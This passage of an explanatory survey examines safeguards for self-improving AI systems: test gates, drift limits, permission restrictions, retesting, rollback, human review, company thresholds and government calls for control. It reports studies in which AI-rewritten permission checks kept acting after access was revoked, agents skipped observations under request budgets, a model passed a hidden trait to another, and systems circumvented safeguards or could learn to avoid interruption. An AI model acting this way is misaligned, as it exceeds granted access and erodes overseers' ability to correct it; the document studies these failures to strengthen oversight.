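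Two contacts, both by the same agent, are too few to show that the new method is less safe. Also, two of the three old runs had kept the original agent, which more often ran out of time to think and so made fewer of the movements that could cause a contact. Even a record of no contacts in 594 independent attempts would not have been conclusive, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200, at 95 percent confidence.

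The condition did lead Yang and Xu to a hazard they had missed. In all their tests on unfamiliar tasks, improved agents touched the table seven times, and the rear of the right finger always made contact first. When the gripper points straight down, this part sits 12 millimetres below the tip, but the robot's tools report only the tip's position. The gate accepted a fact about the robot only if a tool had measured it, so no rule or fact could specify how much clearance the agent needed. Yang and Xu recommend that the software controlling the arm's movements enforce the clearance, whatever the agent has learned.

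Designers can also limit how far behaviour may change. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured this change with a "goal drift index", which combines changes in an answer's meaning, wording, structure and statistical properties. They calibrated the index on 18 tasks, partly using people's judgements of drift, and set the limit at 0.44. They then ran the language model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, mathematics and truthful answers.

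| Type of task | Improvement in quality | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were invented facts, and most of the others were overconfident statements. The drift index barely distinguished tasks with violations from those without, so it would be a poor substitute for checking specific rules. The averages were also low partly because a task stopped if its index passed the limit. The cycles appear to have revised the model's answers rather than its code or weights, so the study is only indirect evidence about self-modification. Sahoo and colleagues found that most of the easy gains came early, and suggested stopping after five to seven cycles.

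### Limits on computing and permissions

A limit on computing is easy to enforce from outside, but it may not limit the actions that cause harm. Yang and Xu allowed their agent only 14 requests to the language model per task. The improved agents they examined used 14 to 26 percent fewer requests than the original, but sent at least as many commands to the robot. They learned to fit a whole sequence of grasping, moving and releasing into one request, and to skip observations that seemed unnecessary. The simulated arm moved exactly as commanded, so skipping observations did little harm. On a real robot, the skipped observations might have revealed that an object had slipped.

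Three of the seven contacts occurred when the agents had 20 requests, so a tight budget was not the only cause of unsafe behaviour. A limit on how low the gripper could go would have addressed the danger more directly than any limit on requests.

Luo and colleagues recommend restricting permissions so that the part that proposes changes has only the files, tools, network access and control of movement it needs for the current experiment. A separate service should control the emergency stop and the limits of the workspace, and decide whether to deploy a new version. Permissions can then grow in stages, from tests in isolated software to physical trials under close supervision. Restricting permissions limits the damage from a bad change that passes the gate, but it may delay useful experiments. Designers must also know which actions are dangerous, and a permission that was harmless for one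 version may be risky for a more capable successor.

### Testing again after conditions change

A program that passed every test last month may be unsafe today because the world around it has changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with programs that had to check whether an agent was allowed to act. Language models rewrote the programs to use less computing power. Every sequence of changes began with a correct program. The tests counted both forbidden actions and failures to do permitted work, so a program could not pass by refusing everything.

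An agent can save computation by modifying its program to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when its own access token changes. This works until the service lets one person delegate permission to another. If the person who delegated the permission loses access, the agent should lose access too, but its token stays the same. The modified program therefore keeps acting, whereas the original would have stopped because it checks permission every time.

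Zhang and colleagues introduced changes like this in 72 histories after four rounds in which all the programs had faced the full set of tests. Of the 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead. Those by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all the original programs.

The researchers then updated the tests and compared four ways of using them. A system could apply the new tests to the program it would edit next, to the program it would run, to both, or to neither. It relied on old results for any program it did not retest.

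| Programs that had to pass the new tests | Unsafe after ten rounds, main tests | Unsafe after ten rounds, new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Program to edit | 22 of 72 | 23 of 72 |
| Program to run | 0 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Both | 0 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Testing only the program that the language model was about to edit gave the model a safe starting point but left the unsafe program running. The last column shows that new tests can also miss failures.

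In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the archives and selection rules of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept selecting an unsafe program through 100 rounds, although each archive contained a correct one. The unsafe program had earned its high score before the change, and the system kept using that score. In a 60-round comparison, recalculating the scores left no unsafe selections on the main tests. Tests with new combinations of events still found 3 unsafe selections, compared with 25 without recalculation.

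Periodic tests that use more computing power can find faults that smaller tests miss, but finding a fault late leaves more to repair. In 72 histories involving user consent, the systems used a smaller set of tests at first and the full set from the fourth round. After twelve rounds, only a third of the programs were safe if the language model kept editing the current program, compared with 90.3 percent if it edited the original program each time. For a program that will run only a few times, larger tests may also use more computing power than the improvement saves.

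### What rollback can restore

Many gates keep the current program unless a candidate passes the tests and performs better than it. This rule can keep a program running after the tests have shown that it is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues gave two language models 42 failed programs each, and each model proposed two repairs per program. In 14 of the 84 cases, the current program and both repairs failed. The usual rule left all 14 unsafe programs running. Returning to the original program instead, based on the same test results, made all 14 cases safe.

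An earlier program can also be a better starting point for repairs. In a related test with weaker models, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe after six rounds when the models edited the failed version, compared with only one when they edited the original. Stronger models repaired most failures from either starting point, but the agent still needed a safe program to run in the meantime.

Rollback discards some improvements, though not necessarily many. In the study's main comparison of 288 sets of matched runs, the system could return to an earlier program only if that program passed the current tests. The final programs were all correct and used over 43 percent less computing than the originals, not counting the computing used for testing. A guard that blocked forbidden actions also prevented unauthorised effects, but some of the programs it guarded failed to do permitted work.

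The system must test the earlier program again because new conditions may have made it unsafe too. When Zhang and colleagues introduced a change that invalidated every program in the archive, the system had to pause until the language model wrote a correct one. Pausing is safe for a program that grants access to files, but it might not be for one that controls a dam during a flood.

These experiments assume that the tests are correct and that the model writing the changes stays the same. They therefore do not show whether rollback would survive in a system that could modify its tests, the model writing the changes or the rollback routine.

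Luo and colleagues point out that rollback restores only the computer's state. It cannot repair a crushed object or a worn gripper. The old program may also not work with newer memory files or equipment, so designers need to restore a compatible set of components.

A model's effects on other AI systems can also survive after a company restores an earlier version of it. Gong and colleagues cite research in which one model passed a trait to another through training data that did not visibly contain the trait. Restoring the first model would leave the trait in the second. The company would need a record of which systems had learned from which others, and would have to test each one. Some harm would remain even then, so limits on what a new version may do have to be in place before it runs.

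### Human approval

A person can reject a change that passes every test but seems wrong for a reason the tests do not cover. The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. If a system proposes 200 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, one day's changes take about 67 hours. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest asking for human attention mainly before irreversible actions, in unfamiliar situations, when measures of success conflict, and when a change affects a safety component.

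When people review changes less often, they may approve the results of many decisions at once. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in September. The company said this meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Reviewers can reject a bad result, but they may not see which earlier choice caused it. Changes to a model's weights are even harder to judge.

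Human help can also mislead a learning system. If a robot starts to drop an object and a person completes the lift, the robot may learn that its own actions led to success. Luo and colleagues recommend recording who was in control at each moment, so that the robot gets no credit for the person's work.

A system might also learn to avoid interruptions because they prevent it from finishing tasks. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning methods, including Q-learning, do not have this problem. Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the best available actions will follow it, so an interruption does not make the action before it look worse. This result covers only what a system learns from being interrupted. An agent that understands its off-switch and plans to keep pursuing its goals still has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

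### Thresholds that developers set

Some AI companies promise stronger safeguards once their models can do a certain amount of AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be OpenAI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up this pace for several months. The framework requires stronger security at the High level, and a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

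Anthropic's 2025 policy also had two thresholds. A model would cross the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

A threshold based on speed is easier to measure than one based on autonomy, but the measurement comes late. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace is well below OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold increase, but in Burtsev's model, self-improvement can become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration. A company also has to decide whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and informed people can disagree about this. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

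Fortune reports that some companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI contributes to improving AI models, while others reserve it for AI that does so fully autonomously. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that it has been going on for years by the first definition, because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

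In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because two systems with equally capable models can pose very different risks. A model that controls its gate might change its own tests, which the same model could not do if it only wrote code for people to review. The institute is still working out the details with developers and researchers. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind.

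### What governments have said

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for stronger control of the most capable AI models. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, says that AI systems have recently circumvented safeguards in tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders want mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. Mandatory tests could provide an independent check on each new version of a system, but the statement itself does not oblige developers to do anything.

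Britain's AI Security Institute has concentrated on voluntary practice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing a model, so tests just before release would come too late for some of them. The institute wants to work with companies on technical practices that could later become formal standards, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

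In November the institute explained its concern about self-improvement in more detail in its *Technical primer*, which defines "recursive self-improvement" as AI research that needs no human intervention. The primer says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. As AI does more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next, and progress could become too fast for people to measure new abilities, assess the risks and test safeguards.

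In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing this process if necessary. They argue that each company and country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This pressure seriously weakens voluntary thresholds, because a company that respects its own limit may fall behind one with a higher limit or none.

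### Ruling out full autonomy or allowing it by degrees

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He worries mainly about speed, because AI works much faster than people and research accelerates as AI does more of it. His colleague Mark Brakel responded to the September call with *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). That month, a group of civil society organisations also used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

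Others think that people could allow self-improvement and still control it. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, argue that oversight may make the process safer. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, writes that the danger comes from a lack of human control combined with rogue agents, not from reaching the threshold of self-improvement itself. On this view, developers could give a system more freedom in stages, as Luo and colleagues propose for robots, and withdraw that freedom if the system failed a test.

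The experiments give some support to graded permission. Zhang and colleagues' safeguards preserved most of the savings, and Yang and Xu's agents improved under rules they could not change. But people wrote those rules, chose the tests and investigated the failures. When Yang and Xu first let their system rewrite its method, it filled the method with instructions for one robot, and none of the rewrites was good enough to adopt. The system produced a version it could adopt only after the researchers added a rule that the method must work for any robot. These results are therefore evidence for self-improvement under human direction, but provide little evidence about a system that also has to maintain its own safeguards.

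That is a good reason to rule out full autonomy for now, at least for systems that could do serious harm. It is a weaker reason to ban it permanently, because future experiments could test whether safeguards survive when a system is allowed to revise them. A graded scheme could include a top level of autonomy that no developer may use until there is evidence that safeguards do survive. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when the evidence was good enough, since the developer would be under pressure to say yes.
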